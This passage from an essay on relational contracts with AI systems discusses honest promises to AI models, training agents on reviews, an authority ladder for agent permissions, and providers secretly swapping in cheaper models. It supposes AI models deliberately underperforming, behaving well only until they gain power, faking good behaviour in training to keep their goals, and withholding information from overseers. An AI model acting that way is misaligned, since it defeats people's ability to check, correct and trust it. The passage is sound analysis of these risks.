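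Concern for its reputation might also lead a developer to keep its promises. Later models will learn from public documents how people treated earlier ones, so Redwood Research recommends building a record of small deals that pay out at once. But a developer chooses what its models read. It can train them on invented documents, as the experiments on reward-seeking did, and write or erase their memories. A worker can ask former colleagues whether the firm paid them. An AI system that tries the same check may be unable to tell whether the colleagues it asks, or the promise itself, are part of a test.

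Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems, for example by inventing situations to test for bad behaviour. It proposes that companies adopt a policy that would let models trust their honest offers. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that people who also see honesty towards AI systems as a moral matter have another reason to keep their promises, which makes those promises easier to believe. It also acknowledges that developers have good reasons to show AI systems false inputs, so an honesty policy has to allow for tests.

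Even a credible promise may not motivate an AI system to be safe and useful. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, treats this as a separate problem from making the commitment credible. A well-funded foundation would not help with motivation.

*A taxonomy of barriers* suggests that human credibility is not the only serious obstacle. An AI company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future. If AI improves very quickly, there may be little time between systems that developers can control without a deal and systems too powerful to want one. A system might also have goals so repugnant that people should not help it pursue them. AI systems also have a credibility problem, since nobody can quickly check whether a system is keeping a promise never to seize power.

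For these reasons, *A taxonomy of barriers* favours deals that both sides can complete soon, such as paying a model to stop deliberately underperforming on tasks that are easy to check. Such deals need less trust, but they lose the main advantage of a relational contract, because a developer that pays only for what it can verify immediately is paying on a metric again.

### Changing the agent instead of paying it

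A principal can also use reviews to shape an AI agent's behavior without promising it anything. If a developer uses a reviewer's marks in training, the agent will do more of whatever earned high marks, even if it doesn't expect a reward or know that anyone reviewed its work.

The reneging constraint does not arise when a developer evaluates an AI agent it is training. A firm that calls good work bad can keep the bonus, but a developer that does so saves nothing and trains its agent to do worse. The developer therefore doesn't have to destroy money or risk ending a relationship to prove that its private reviews are honest. Its reviews still have to be accurate, because training on flawed ones can teach an agent to please its graders.

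The marks can also cover results that a narrow task leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might be rewarded partly for the network's growth or for a lack of bad publicity. They compare this to selling a firm to its manager, who then bears all the consequences of his decisions. They also apply the multitask argument to self-driving cars. If a developer can reward speed accurately but can't reliably reward courtesy to other drivers, the developer may do better to weaken the reward for speed.

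Customers usually can't retrain the agents they use, but they can choose between them. A company might give the same work to three agents, have its maintainers review the results and keep using the agent that did best. Among human employees, such a contest also gives people a reason to try harder. With AI agents, it is useful even if they never learn the result and their effort doesn't change.

A customer can also decide how much an agent may do. The highest level of Su's "authority ladder" requires the principal's approval for every action.

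| Level | What the agent may do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read files, mail and calendars | Nothing |
| 1 | Write drafts | One verified review period |
| 2 | Send messages and invitations | A good record with no incidents |
| 3 | Run code and use paid services | A better record and money in reserve |
| 4 | Spend money, sign or delete things | Approval each time |

An agent gains authority as it builds a good record and loses it after a verified incident. A human employee would work to earn such promotions. The principal benefits even if the agent is indifferent to them, because a good record is evidence that the agent can be trusted with more authority.

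This approach works less well with an agent that does look ahead. An agent that wants the power to spend money may behave well only until it gets that power. One that wants to keep its present goals may behave well in training so that training doesn't change them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield foresaw a related problem, in which a robot expects people to rewrite its reward function and withholds information to influence the result. Redwood Research would offer a deal to such agents. So the case for making promises to AI systems is strongest where training has failed and the developer suspects this but can't be sure.

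### The customer and the developer

An AI agent usually has a company behind it that wants to be paid, remembers its customers and expects to deal with them again. A customer may have an ordinary relational contract with that company, even if neither the customer nor the company could have one with the agent.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies one way such a company could cheat. A customer pays for a strong model but can't see which model produced the answer, so the provider can secretly use a cheaper one. The paper proposes a formal contract that pays according to quality. The customer starts with a cheap check, such as a small set of tests, and pays for a thorough one only if the first result makes it worthwhile.

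The cost of checking which model a provider used can cancel out the whole gain from using the good one. In one of their examples, put in dollars, the good model costs the provider $1 to run and is worth $2 to the customer, while the cheap model costs nothing and is worth nothing. The customer can tell them apart only by paying $1 for an inspection. Since the customer also has to pay the provider $1 for the work, getting the good model costs $2 in total and leaves the customer with no gain.

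Repeated dealing can avoid most of that cost. Suppose the customer pays $1.50 a job, inspects one job in ten at random, and leaves for good if the provider has cheated. Cheating saves the provider $1 but brings a one-in-ten chance of losing the customer, so it doesn't pay if the customer's future business is worth at least $10. The provider makes a profit of 50 cents a job, so that takes 20 more jobs, ignoring interest. Inspections now cost 10 cents a job on average, and the customer keeps 40 cents.

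But the customer has to keep inspecting, even after years of finding nothing wrong. Saig and colleagues note that a promise to inspect at a certain rate can be hard to enforce, and a provider that knows the inspections have stopped can start to cheat.

The two companies also need to agree on what good work is. A provider might believe it owes the customer code that passes the tests, while the customer expects code that its maintainers would accept. As at CS First Boston, they might not notice the difference for a long time, until a model that did better on the tests began to write code that the maintainers would not accept.
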